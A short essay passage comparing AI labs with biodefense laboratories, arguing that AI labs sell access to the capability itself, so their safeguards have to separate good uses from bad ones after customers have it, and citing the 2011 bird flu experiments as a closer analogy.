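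The products differ too. A biodefense laboratory can distribute an anthrax vaccine while keeping the pathogen locked up. AI labs sell access to the capability itself, so their safeguards have to separate good uses from bad ones after customers have it. The 2011 experiments that made bird flu more transmissible are a closer match, but those researchers had no customers for the virus.
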